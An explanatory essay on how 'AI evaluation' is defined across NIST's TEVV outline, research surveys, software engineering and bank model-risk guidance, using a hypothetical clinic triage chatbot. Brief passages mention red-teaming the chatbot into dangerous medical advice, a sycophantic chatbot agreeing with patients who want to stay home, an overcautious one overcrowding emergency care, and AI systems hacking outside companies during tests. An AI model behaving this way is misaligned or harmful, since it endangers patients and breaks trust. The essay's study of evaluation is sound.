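# AI evaluation as an umbrella term: testing, verification, validation, benchmarking and impact assessment

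## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system?

AI evaluation uses a documented method to determine how far an AI system, or part of one, meets stated criteria. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, hospitals and companies before buying them, and government institutes to find out whether the most capable models are dangerous. Their methods vary widely. One team runs a model through a thousand exam questions, while another watches nurses work with it for a month or writes a report on who could be harmed if a city adopts it. Engineers, doctors and lawyers called most of these activities testing, verification, validation or impact assessment long before there was much AI to evaluate, and not all of them accept "evaluation" as a name for all of these activities.

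The broad sense of "evaluation" comes from general engineering usage. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) takes its definition from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the international vocabulary of software engineering. The vocabulary has two entries for the term: "systematic determination of the extent to which an entity meets its specified criteria", and an action that assesses the value of something. The two can give different results, because a product may meet all its criteria and still be worth little if the criteria were badly chosen.

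### The five parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has a target, a criterion, a method, evidence and a judgement. The target is the thing being examined, and the criterion is what would count as good, or good enough. The method is the procedure that produces the evidence. A specified, repeatable procedure that measures one defined characteristic is testing in the strict sense, but interviews and document reviews are also methods. The evidence may be a score, a list of failures or a comparison between two groups of people. The judgement is a conclusion about how the evidence compares with the criterion, and someone acts on it, for example by buying the product, delaying its release or sending it back for repair.

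Evaluation requires judgement as well as evidence, but people tend to leave out the judgement, as though the evidence already contained it. Scriven (1999), in *The Nature of Evaluation Part I*, held that an evaluative conclusion needs both factual premises, about what the thing is and does, and value premises, which come from sources such as law, professional standards, ethics and studies of what users need. A complex case may have several hundred premises, and Scriven considered combining them far removed from ordinary statistical inference. A score of 87%, for example, is a factual premise, and whether it is acceptable depends on how the failures in the other 13% affect people.

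It therefore makes sense to start planning an evaluation from the decision it will inform. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises advice from AISI's French counterpart that evaluators short of time and money should first settle which decision the work is for, who will make it, and which findings would change it.

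### Model, system and system in use

Evaluators need to specify their target more carefully than they usually do, because one product name can cover several different things. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model with its tools, instructions, safeguards and interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the architecture that fixes how a computer calculates with them. The standing instructions that a company gives the model (the "system prompt") are not part of it, and neither is a database that the model consults while answering. Filters on inputs and outputs are a borderline case, since some contain trained parameters of their own. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, draws a similar distinction in its recitals, where a model needs further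 components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system.

The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not settled. Sun and colleagues gathered 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and found many of them ambiguous about where it lies. Courts have had to deal with this ambiguity. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, a court convicted the developers of producing obscene material because it traced the app's behaviour to components they had put around the model. An evaluation of the model alone could easily have missed that behaviour.

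A system in use is broader still, because it includes the people, the workflow and the pressures around the software. Holmes and colleagues describe a hypothetical railway company that buys software to rank job applicants. Recruiters with too many applications and too little time come to trust whoever is at the top of the list. Measuring the ranking model alone could not reveal this habit, so someone has to observe the recruiters.

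### One chatbot and seven questions

A hypothetical clinic wants a chatbot that tells patients how urgently to seek care. A patient types in symptoms and gets one of four answers: call an ambulance, come in today, book an appointment, or manage the symptoms at home. The chatbot uses a general-purpose model, meaning one that is trained for no single use and that others build into many systems. The vendor has added instructions, a file of the clinic's opening hours and a filter that blocks replies about drug doses.

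The vendor begins with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. The model answers 174 of 200 exam questions correctly, or 87%. These questions are a sample of all those the examiners could have set, and another 200 would have produced a slightly different score. A confidence interval is the range of values that remain plausible given this sampling variation, here about 82% to 91% at the customary 95% level. The interval accounts only for sampling variation. Exam questions are tidier than patients' messages, so a thousand more exam questions would narrow the range without making it a better estimate of how well the model handles those messages.

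Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, the set of stated conditions, or requirements, that its builders worked to. For example, a specification might require every reply to show the emergency number. If ordinary code prints the number at the foot of the page, an engineer can confirm this by reading the code. If the vendor has instructed the model to include it, the engineer can only send many messages and count the failures. Even with no failures, the engineer can say only that the number appeared in all 3,000 replies checked, not that it always will. Much of what the clinic wants isn't in the specification at all. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out in *Evaluation*, an encyclopedia-style entry, that AI often lacks a written specification because developers convey the task through examples or feedback.

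Validation is checking that a system meets the needs of a particular intended use. A clinic validating a chatbot, for example, would check whether it serves the clinic's patients. They may be older than the people the vendor had in mind, many may write in Portuguese, and the nearest emergency department may be forty minutes away. Writers differ over whose purposes count. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe validation as a check against the designers' intention. Scriven, in *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, insists that sensible people judge products by users' needs and never by makers' intentions. Scriven's standard suits the clinic better, because a vendor may have fully succeeded in building a chatbot for young office workers that doesn't serve the clinic's patients.

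Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or break its rules. The clinic asks a nurse and a security tester to spend a week trying to talk the chatbot into telling a man with crushing chest pain to sleep it off. One success proves that the chatbot can give this advice, but gives little idea how often it would, since few patients write like security testers. A week without a success does not show that the chatbot is safe. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) name this as a major limitation of the whole approach.

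The clinic still needs a user trial to find out whether patients choose better care with the chatbot than without it. It might give the chatbot to 300 volunteers picked at random, let another 300 do whatever they normally would, and compare the two groups' choices, much as researchers have done in a real trial of medical chatbots. The difference is the uplift, the improvement in people's performance that access to an AI system causes. Even this word has no agreed scope. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, while the UK institute uses "uplift studies" for research on how bad actors might use AI to do harm.

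An impact assessment is a structured account of a system's likely or actual effects on people and society, usually made as part of a decision about its use. Patients who need advice at night may benefit from the chatbot. Patients who read poorly may be worse off, and so may nurses if they are held responsible for its mistakes. An overly cautious chatbot could do very well in every test above and still overcrowd the emergency department by sending in people with colds.

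The clinic's board eventually has to decide whether the chatbot is good enough to switch on. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, that triggers an action. For example, the board might decide to keep the chatbot off if it sends home more than one in 200 true emergencies. Scriven calls minimum levels of this kind "bars", and a candidate that misses one is rejected however well it does on everything else. A ranking cannot replace a threshold, because a model can top a leaderboard and still not be good enough to use.

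Set against the parts of an evaluation, the activities differ in nearly every column.

| Activity | Usual target | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Model | Correct answers, relative to other models | A score |
| Verification | System | The written requirements | Inspection results, counts of violations |
| Validation | System in its intended setting | The needs of that use | Results with the clinic's own kind of cases |
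| Red teaming | Model or system | Rules that it should never break | Examples of failure |
| User trial | System in use | Better choices by patients | A difference between groups |
| Impact assessment | System in use and the people around it | Benefits and harms, and who bears them | A reasoned account, partly a forecast |
| Threshold | Whatever the other evidence describes | A level fixed in advance | None of its own |

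US government agencies group testing, evaluation, verification and validation under the initials TEVV, and the standards agency NIST has its own definitions of these terms. Evaluation continues after a system is approved. CHAI's *Definitions*, a glossary for health-care AI, places four stages before a system goes live and two after. The two later stages are a pilot, which informs the decision on wider use, and general deployment with monitoring.

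### How the word narrowed and widened again

For most of the history of AI, researchers used "evaluation" in a much narrower sense, and before that they hardly measured at all. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) includes recollections from senior language researchers, who described an era of toy demonstrations and "patient money" from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which asked for no deliverables. One recalled the performance metric of the day as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

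The change began in speech recognition and machine translation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, who from the mid-1980s promoted what became the Common Task Framework. The framework was a response to criticism that glamorous theories had distracted the field from actual performance. Participants all worked on the same concrete problem with the same data and were judged by their accuracy on a separate evaluation set. DARPA adopted the framework in the late 1980s and, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes, had the money and authority to make it the norm.

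Machine learning developed in the same way. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online as the UCI repository. Researchers trained their algorithms on one portion of a dataset, tested them on the rest and ranked them by the results. An image-classification contest that ran from 2010 to 2017 then became the showcase for deep learning, the method behind today's models. After these successes, people came to use "evaluation" to mean a benchmark score, and some still do. For example, the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Evaluation* defines the term as measuring a model's performance on a set of benchmark tasks.

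Research practice matches the glossary. Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and put 72 under benchmarking, 13 under safety-focused "evals" such as red teaming, and 4 under measuring real-world impact. The gap between benchmarking and impact is wide, although they chose the papers themselves and suspect that benchmarking is over-represented.

A single score on a single task made sense for a speech recogniser but was much less useful for a general-purpose model, which anyone could use for almost any purpose, including harmful ones. Developers and governments started to want evidence about danger as well as skill. The EU AI Act uses the word "evaluation" in both a narrower and a broader sense. As Burden and colleagues observe, one article refers to capabilities "evaluated" with technical tools, and another requires developers to perform "model evaluation" to identify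 and mitigate systemic risks. Their own definition is broader than either, covering both the behaviour of AI systems and their effects on society, as a guide to decisions about use. Governments have since converged on the term. In December 2025 the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members, had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

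Some researchers prefer a narrow definition of evaluation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) separates evaluation from risk assessment and criticizes the confusion of the two. In this view, evaluation is strictly empirical. It involves running the system to see whether failures occur, how often and under what conditions, so an impact assessment written before launch would not qualify.

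### A good answer to a different question

The dispute over the word matters because people often confuse the questions. In the invented clinic, the vendor might report that its chatbot scored 87% on a medical exam, then call it "clinically validated" in the sales brochure. The clinic's manager would then tell the board that the chatbot had passed its safety evaluation. The board wanted to know whether patients would choose better care, but it would vote yes based on a test that involved no patients.

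Experts also conflate these terms. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's centre for AI standards, calls for "consistent verification against safety benchmarks". This could sensibly mean setting a required pass mark on each benchmark and verifying that a system reaches it. That would leave open whether the system is safe, which is presumably what Taylor's readers care about. Taylor's examples also differ more than the phrase suggests. One is a set of new mathematical proofs, which others can check line by line. Another is a run of incidents in which AI systems hacked outside companies during tests, and there is no comparable way to check that a system will not do this again.

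The term "capability evaluation" can cover two different questions. Burden and colleagues note that developers and regulators use it for testing whether a model is safe to deploy, while businesses use it for testing whether a model can take over a task. A high score in chemistry might worry the regulator and please the business. Holmes and colleagues see the result in organisations that have no evaluation staff of their own. These organisations borrow whatever measures are available and base deployment decisions on numbers that look rigorous but may be poor predictors of what will happen on site.

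The error can also exaggerate danger. If the clinic's security tester needed forty attempts and a page of deceptive prompting to get one piece of dangerous advice, a headline that the chatbot "tells heart attack patients to go to bed" would present a red-team finding as though it came from a user trial.

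## How do the leading definitions arrange the parts of evaluation?

The clinic's manager would have been less likely to confuse an exam score with a safety evaluation if the vendor, the manager and the board had shared a vocabulary. NIST, the US standards agency, has been trying to supply one. Its *Outline*, released in July 2025, is a 17-page plan for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Most of it concerns how organisations should plan and document such work, but a short table defines the four terms and shows how they relate.

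### NIST's four terms

In NIST's scheme, evaluation is the overarching concept. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many evaluation methods. The initials TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) can misleadingly suggest four activities of equal rank or four steps in a sequence.

NIST defines evaluation as determining whether, or how far, a target meets a set of criteria. The work can be quantitative, qualitative or both, but evaluators must define and document their method and their criteria, which may be objectives, specifications or metrics. An expert's informal impression of a chatbot, without documented criteria or a method, is not an evaluation in this sense. NIST's examples are a company comparing software vendors and an assessor checking whether an AI system conforms to a standard.

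NIST takes its definition of verification from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. It gives the example of a provider who wants confirmation that a finished system meets the client's specifications. The person checking the system needs those specifications but doesn't need to know much about the client.

The definition of validation also comes from ISO 9000. Validation requires knowing the use, the setting and the particular organisation's needs, which affects who can do it. NIST points out that a model's developer understands the model but rarely knows what resellers, service providers and end users will do with it, while the end user has the opposite problem. The clinic's vendor could verify its chatbot alone but would need the clinic's help to validate it.

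Testing has the strictest definition of the four because it requires measurable characteristics and a repeatable procedure. Examples include counting how many questions in a dataset a system answers as expected, and sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under load.

Because goals and methods vary independently, one piece of work can have two labels. The clinic's engineer used testing for verification when sending 3,000 messages to check for the emergency number. Reading the code would have been verification without testing, and interviewing nurses about their patients' needs could be part of a validation that involves no testing.

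Some evaluations are neither verification nor validation. Suppose a government institute tests whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. No specification requires that ability and no customer needs it, so the criterion is a limit the model should stay below. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities is like this, and NIST's table has no more specific name for it than "evaluation".

The requirement that a test be repeatable is also harder to meet than it looks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce the score. The developers may well have those settings on file, but an outsider working from the published record could seldom repeat the procedure exactly.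 A strict reader of NIST's definition might therefore hesitate to call such a result a test.

### Does an evaluation need a pass mark?

People who run public leaderboards usually rank models by score and leave others to decide what score is good enough. This still counts as evaluation under NIST's definition, which is about "to what extent" a target meets the criteria and so doesn't require a cut-off. If a model gets 87% of the answers right, the answer key is the criterion and 87% is the extent to which the model meets it. A company can also find the best of several vendors without setting a pass mark.

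This makes NIST's definition easy to satisfy. It covers both the vendor's exam and the evidence about patients that the board wanted, so the vendor can truthfully say it has evaluated the model even though the board can reasonably complain that nobody has evaluated what matters.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) distinguish criteria from metrics. A criterion is an aspect of the output that makes it good, such as correctness or fluency, and a metric is a mathematical function that scores it. They warn that people who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric was appropriate. The clinic's criterion might be sound advice about urgency, and the share of exam questions answered correctly is one metric for that, though probably a poor one.

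Open-ended red teaming is a harder case. Suppose the clinic tells its nurse and its security tester to look for anything alarming, and the nurse notices that the chatbot agrees with patients who want to stay at home, as long as they sound confident. No requirement mentions this behaviour, so the nurse has to recognise it as a problem before anyone can write a rule against it.

NIST's definition covers the nurse's week if "no advice that would alarm a nurse" counts as an objective, even a vague one. A stricter reading would exclude the week because nobody had defined the criterion in advance. The looser reading fits the rest of the outline better, because NIST accepts that evaluators may leave a concept abstract. Its example is user satisfaction, which an organisation could break down into metrics or ask about in a survey. NIST warns that working with abstract concepts may reduce validity,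 precision and reliability.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls red teaming a subset of TEVV in *AI Red Teaming*. But it also defines red teaming as evaluation by a third party, which would exclude the in-house exercises that AI companies also call red teaming. NIST notes in its outline that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses within AI and in other fields, and that the standard should avoid this inconsistency.

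Research into how models behave fits NIST's definition of evaluation least well. For example, *The Reversal Curse* found that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" failed to learn that "B is A". This work tested the models in NIST's sense, but it did so to test a hypothesis, not to judge whether the models were good enough for some purpose. Calling it an evaluation requires inventing a standard that the models fell short of.

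UK AISI is more lenient, requiring only that evaluators specify beforehand what they are evaluating for. The nurse's search and the reversal experiment would both meet this condition, since each had a purpose from the start. This seems the better rule for research. There is more reason to require criteria in a standard that buyers and sellers will rely on, because a seller who states no criterion can declare almost any result a success.

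### Where effects on people fit

NIST's table has no row for impact assessment. NIST's general definition of evaluation might cover it, since the definition allows qualitative work and many kinds of objective. But the outline's typical target is a product or service, and an overcrowded emergency department is not a characteristic of the clinic's chatbot. NIST also concedes that TEVV methods may never fully address some heavily debated objectives, including some about ethical behaviour.

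A year later, NIST gave impact a much larger role in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft numbered NIST AI 200-2 and released for comment on 7 August 2026. NIST describes the framework as a structured approach to assessing the "real-world impact and outcomes" of AI systems. An organisation uses it to design its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, that puts a system through a set of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to what the organisation wants to measure.

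*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) explains the four stages of the design process to compliance staff. In the first, "articulate and organize", the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. The clinic might write down that it wants fewer needless visits and no increase in missed emergencies. In the second, "define and construct", it would decide what to measure and how, perhaps by running old cases through the chatbot and holding a two-week pilot with real patients. It would carry these out in the third stage, "apply and measure". In the fourth, "synthesize and interrogate", it would interpret the results together and ask what it can conclude from them. If the chatbot did well on old cases but patients in the pilot ignored its advice, the clinic would have to try to explain the difference at this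 stage.

NIST does not give organisations a standard list of tests, and Marks thinks this flexibility is much of the framework's value. According to Marks, the draft cites Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, and recommends several complementary methods, including real-world testing. Marks worries that compliance departments will turn the framework into a checklist anyway and report that a system has "passed TEVV".

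The framework includes effects in TEVV, but from the organisation's point of view. NIST's abstract describes systems that meet individual or organisational goals while minimising negative impacts. Much will depend on whose goals are listed at the first stage. The clinic's managers might well think of patients and waiting times but forget the nurses who are blamed for bad advice.

NIST has not settled its vocabulary either. A year after publishing its table, the agency was inviting public comments, and the first item for comment was the definition and use of four terms in the table: testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Comments closed on 6 October 2026.

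Other projects also do not clearly separate testing a system from studying its effects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accepts CISA's placement of red teaming within TEVV but argues that red teams should also study long-term consequences, including changes in users' behaviour and in the workforce. A week of hostile prompting is unlikely to reveal changes in the workforce, so this would bring red teaming much closer to impact research.

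*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) starts from benchmarking and argues for examining how models behave over sustained conversations, taking the user's circumstances into account, and ultimately relating that behaviour to validated human outcomes. The last step matters most for classification because, until researchers make that connection, a good score is evidence about the model's behaviour, and any effect on people is an inference from it.

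### Six research traditions

NIST tries to say how people should use the words, whereas Burden and colleagues looked at what researchers do. Their broad definition covers societal impact, and it includes forecasts because it refers to "anticipating" as well as measuring. They leave out studies of what people think about AI, and they also leave out work on the inner mechanisms of models because it does not measure behaviour directly.

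They labelled each paper in their survey by its goals, its methods and the kind of people who did the work, and identified six "paradigms". A few papers belong to two, so the paradigms' shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Paradigm | What the researchers want to know | Typical evidence | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system does better under the same conditions | Average scores on standard tasks | 72 (57%) |
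| Exploratory | Whether a hypothesis about a system's behaviour is true | Results on tasks built for the purpose | 18 (14%) |
| Construct-oriented | How much of some underlying ability a system has | Estimates from a statistical model of its answers | 15 (12%) |
| Evals | Whether a system can cause harm or break safety rules | Worst cases, often from red teaming | 13 (10%) |
| TEVV | Whether behaviour stays within known bounds | Guarantees, or bounds on failure | 10 (8%) |
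| Real-world impact | What difference a system makes to people using it | Comparisons with and without AI, or between systems | 4 (3%) |

Few of the papers chosen by Burden and colleagues study real-world impact. The researchers suggest this is likely because experiments with people bring ethical constraints and practical difficulties, and are slow, so a study may finish after the system it examined is out of date.

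Even the four impact papers study something narrower than the "societal impact" in the definition. Burden and colleagues present two of them as typical. One studied how helpful people found language models for mathematics. The other compared a model's research ideas with those of human experts, and reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel but less feasible. Both studies are useful, but neither measures an effect on society.

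Burden and colleagues use "TEVV" much more narrowly than NIST does. For them, it is a tradition that grew out of formal software verification, in which engineers try to prove or bound how a system will behave. It is most common in work on self-driving cars and on systems that learn by trial and error. NIST uses the term for the whole family of activities, including dataset scores and user interviews. TEVV therefore covers nearly all of evaluation in NIST's usage, but 8% of it in Burden and colleagues'.

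### The definitions side by side

Carro and colleagues limit their definition to what AI systems can and cannot do, and explicitly exclude studies of effects after deployment. They accept estimating risk as a purpose of evaluation, so their definition includes a test of whether a model could plan a cyberattack, but not a count of the attacks that people carried out with it. A laboratory study of whether novices plan better attacks with the model's help is hard to classify. It has human participants and measures the effect of assistance, like the studies they exclude, but it can take place before the model is deployed.

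*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls AI evaluation "a contested umbrella" in its glossary. The definition there covers any systematic assessment of capabilities, behaviour, safety or real-world effects, and includes benchmarks, red teaming and randomised trials as subtypes.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats evaluation and verification as parallel categories, instead of making verification part of evaluation. It uses "evaluation" to mean measuring what a model does and "verification" to mean checking whether claims about the model hold. This sense of verification differs from checking a system against its requirements. The paper counts capability tests, red teaming and uplift studies as evaluation, and audits, certification and conformity assessment as verification. NIST, by contrast,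 gives a conformity assessor's work as one of its two examples of evaluation.

| Source | Target | Criterion | Timing | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's outline | A product, service or system | Required and documented | Any stage, with results that can go out of date | No separate place |
| NIST's TEVV-Athlon | An AI system that an organisation wants to assess | The organisation's objectives | As needed | A main aim |
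| Burden and colleagues | Systems, components, algorithms and their impact | None required, but results should inform decisions | Measurement and forecasts | Included |
| Carro and colleagues | What a system can and cannot do | Aspects of the output, such as correctness | No fixed sequence | Excluded after deployment |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Capabilities, behaviour, safety and effects | None named | No fixed stage | Included |
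| *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* | A model, or a system built on it | None, but a law must identify what is measured | Recorded for each legal provision | Partly, through uplift studies |

The definitions differ mostly because the groups had different purposes. NIST wants wording that buyers and sellers can use with each other, so it insists on criteria and documents. Researchers who survey a field need a definition broad enough to cover the papers they review. Carro and colleagues wanted a common structure for describing capability tests, and a trial with human participants would have needed a rather different structure.

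### What critics wanted NIST to change

Business groups generally welcomed the outline. TechNet, which represents technology executives, praised a framework flexible enough to suit different systems. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, commended the drafting process on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Two other responses were more critical of the boundaries NIST had set.

Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million public AI models, objected that NIST looked at evaluation only through TEVV. It listed the six paradigms from Burden and colleagues' survey and asked NIST to present TEVV as one of them. The objection is partly a misunderstanding, or at least a clash between the two meanings of TEVV. NIST's table puts evaluation at the top and lists scoring a system on a dataset as an example of testing, so it already includes benchmarks.

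Hugging Face's more specific request, that the concept map include construct-oriented work, is more convincing. Such work tries to measure an underlying ability and not just performance on a particular set of tasks. For example, an evaluator might reorder the options in a multiple-choice question, or make it fill-in-the-blank, to see whether the model still answers correctly. NIST's definition of testing refers to "measurable and operationalized characteristics", which implies that someone has already turned the ability into something measurable. Hugging Face wanted guidance on that earlier step and on how to show that it had been done well.

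The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, asked for separate guidance on general-purpose models. It compared these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program can make mistakes and nobody can formally verify it, but its inputs and outputs are limited and its risks are well understood, so writing requirements for it is fairly easy. The possible uses of a general-purpose model are far harder to list in advance. This makes NIST's scheme hard to apply to such models, since verification needs stated requirements and validation needs a known use.

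The Forum recommended that NIST draw on practices the Forum had documented using its member firms' expertise. Its account of the problem can be right even if its members would benefit from the solution it proposes, but other evaluators should have a say in whether those practices become the standard.

It also complained that the outline mentions models and systems without defining either or explaining how their evaluations should differ. NIST comes close to explaining the difference in its own text, which gives the example of an organisation that checks the security of its model, ignores the surrounding infrastructure and wrongly believes it has assessed the security of the system.

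The Forum also suggested that evaluators who want to measure risk directly should often consider marginal risk, meaning the risk that a system adds to what people could already do with other tools. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock poses little marginal risk if a library book explains it equally well. Using marginal risk would change the criterion, because the result would depend on the alternatives as well as the system, and could change even if the system stayed the same.

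None of these comments has yet led to a standard. NIST's outline was the first step towards a "zero draft", a thorough proposal that the agency develops with public comments and then hands over to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee proposes the draft and its international counterpart, SC 42, takes it up, the usual negotiations will begin, and NIST will have no more influence than any ordinary contributor. By 30 July 2026, NIST had published a full draft on its other pilot topic, documentation for models and datasets, but still listed TEVV as a "draft outline", so the table is at least two stages away from being a standard.

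### The case for a broad term, and against it

The simplest argument for a broad term is that people who work together need a common vocabulary. NIST expects that a shared understanding of what it means to verify a system would help organisations deal with their suppliers and make internal decisions. Anyone summarising the whole field also needs a word for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), produced with over 100 experts, brings together evidence on capabilities, emerging risks and safety, and no single method could produce all of it.

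A broad term also makes it easier to combine methods. NIST gives the example of an evaluator who interviews users about their needs and then benchmarks a system against those needs. Burden and colleagues found that leading developers already combine benchmarks with safety evals, but that other combinations are fairly rare. A broad definition would help the clinic's manager notice when a user trial is missing, instead of seeing it as an optional addition to a benchmark.

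Researchers outside computer science also use the word "evaluation". *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses it where social scientists have usually written "assessment", to signal that its methods align with those of computer science and AI governance.

The main argument against a broad term is that it suggests a single standard of proof. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that people use "evaluation" as though it meant one method or one inferential standard, although the studies it covers differ greatly in rigour and in what they can show. A benchmark typically shows how a model did on certain tasks. Records of real use can show that people who use a system more also do better work, but not that the system is the reason. Showing that access to the system caused an improvement requires a design that can distinguish the system's effect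 from other explanations, such as random assignment.

The amount of evidence needed also varies. For a new causal claim, the same guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005. Roughly, this means that if the AI made no difference, a result at least this extreme should turn up in fewer than one in 200 trials. That threshold would make no sense for the clinic's red-team exercise, where one successful attack is proof enough. An engineer who reads the code for the emergency number may need no statistics. A sales brochure could describe any of these as "rigorously evaluated", and its readers couldn't tell which was meant.

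Narrow definitions make omissions explicit. Carro and colleagues state that their framework leaves out real-world effects, so readers should not treat a capability score as evidence about them. But work that falls outside a narrow definition can come to seem like someone else's job.

NIST's arrangement partly answers the objection by attaching a goal and a method to the general word. "We validated the chatbot by interviewing patients" is much harder to misread than "we evaluated the chatbot". This wording doesn't show how strong the conclusion is, so NIST also wants evaluators to report what they could not measure and how uncertain their results are. In practice people abbreviate, and the guidelines on randomised trials note that "evals" most often means benchmark-style tests in industry but can also cover red teaming and studies with people. They also note that a model that "passes evals"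 may never have been studied for its effects on users.

A sensible compromise is to use the broad term when planning and the narrow ones when reporting. The clinic's board should ask for an evaluation in the widest sense, so that it covers the effects on patients. When the results come back, the board should require them to be described in narrower terms, such as "tested" or "validated", and not only as "evaluated".

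## Why do other professions use the same words differently?

Narrow terms help only if a report's writers and readers give them the same meaning. The clinic's board might include a retired banker, a software engineer and a doctor, who have each used "validated" at work to mean something different. Their professions adopted these words long before medical chatbots were sold. People who work on AI have borrowed terms from several professions, and this has caused much of the present dispute over vocabulary.

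### Software engineering: two ways to fail

Software engineers traditionally write down what a program must do before they build it. The programmers may then fail to follow these requirements, or the requirements may describe something that nobody needs. In 1984 the American software engineer Barry Boehm expressed these two problems as questions, which textbooks such as *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeat. Verification answers "am I building the product right?", and validation answers "am I building the right product?"

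UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) include a sample requirement that happens to show why engineers need both: the doors of a train shall open when the train is stopped, and the software passes if they open once the speed reaches zero. Software that did this would pass verification, but it would also open the doors whenever the train stopped in a tunnel, which validation should catch.

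The slides list testing as one of the accepted methods of verification, alongside analysis, demonstration and inspection. The engineering association IEEE (2025) also treats testing as one part of a larger activity. The current edition of its standard 1012 calls that activity "verification and validation", and includes analysis, evaluation, review, inspection and assessment in it as well. NIST's table reverses this order by putting evaluation on top. NIST (1989) used the older arrangement in a publication on software quality, which described verification and validation as a broad engineering approach.

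Even software engineers have never used "verification" and "validation" quite consistently. The slides also quote Boehm's formal definitions, in which verification compares the product of each development phase with the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation checks whether the finished software meets its requirements. Under the definitions in NIST's table, both are verification. Boehm's question about the right product is much closer to what people now mean by validation.

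### Banking: validation as the broad word

Bank supervisors use "validation" as the broad term for any activity that might reveal a bad model, before or after it causes a loss. This is probably because checking a lending model against a specification can't settle whether it works. The model forecasts which borrowers will default, and the bank has to lend the money before it can find out whether the forecasts were right, which may take years.

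The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a bulletin called "Model Validation" in 2000. In 2011 the OCC replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, developed jointly with the Federal Reserve. The new guidance covers everything a bank should do about the risk of relying on models, but validation is still central. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for it.

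The deposit insurer's version of the same text, the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines validation as work "intended to verify that models are performing as expected", in line with both their design objectives and their business uses. That covers both of Boehm's questions. Validation has three core elements:

- Evaluation of conceptual soundness, in which reviewers examine the theory, data and assumptions behind the model.
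- Ongoing monitoring, which includes "process verification" (checking that the inputs and code work as designed) and "benchmarking".
- Outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares the model's output with what really happened.

In banking, evaluation, verification and benchmarking are all parts of validation. "Benchmarking" also has a different meaning. A bank benchmarks a credit model by comparing its estimates with outside data or with those of another model, perhaps one from a vendor. There is no answer key, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate but doesn't show which is wrong.

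Machine learning relies heavily on checking a model against data kept out of training (a holdout sample). The FDIC considers this an important part of development, but its guidance says it is no substitute for back-testing, which compares the model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period the developers did not use. A model built on loans from a boom may do very well on other loans from the same boom and still forecast poorly in a downturn.

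Supervisors also said that validators generally should not have built the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Validators need enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The guidance calls this "effective challenge".

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). It keeps validation as the broad term, and the components are still conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. Much of the rest is less strict. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies now judge the quality of validation by the rigour of the review rather than the reviewers' position in the organisation.

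Two of the changes bring banking closer to machine learning. The agencies accept that examining a model's theory may be impractical for some models, and suggest measures of interpretability or comparison with other models instead. They also count tests done during development as one possible form of outcomes analysis, and their discussion of outcomes no longer says that holdout samples can't substitute for back-testing. A bank could reasonably read this as permission to rely more on developers' own tests, although outcomes analysis still means comparing a model's output with real events.

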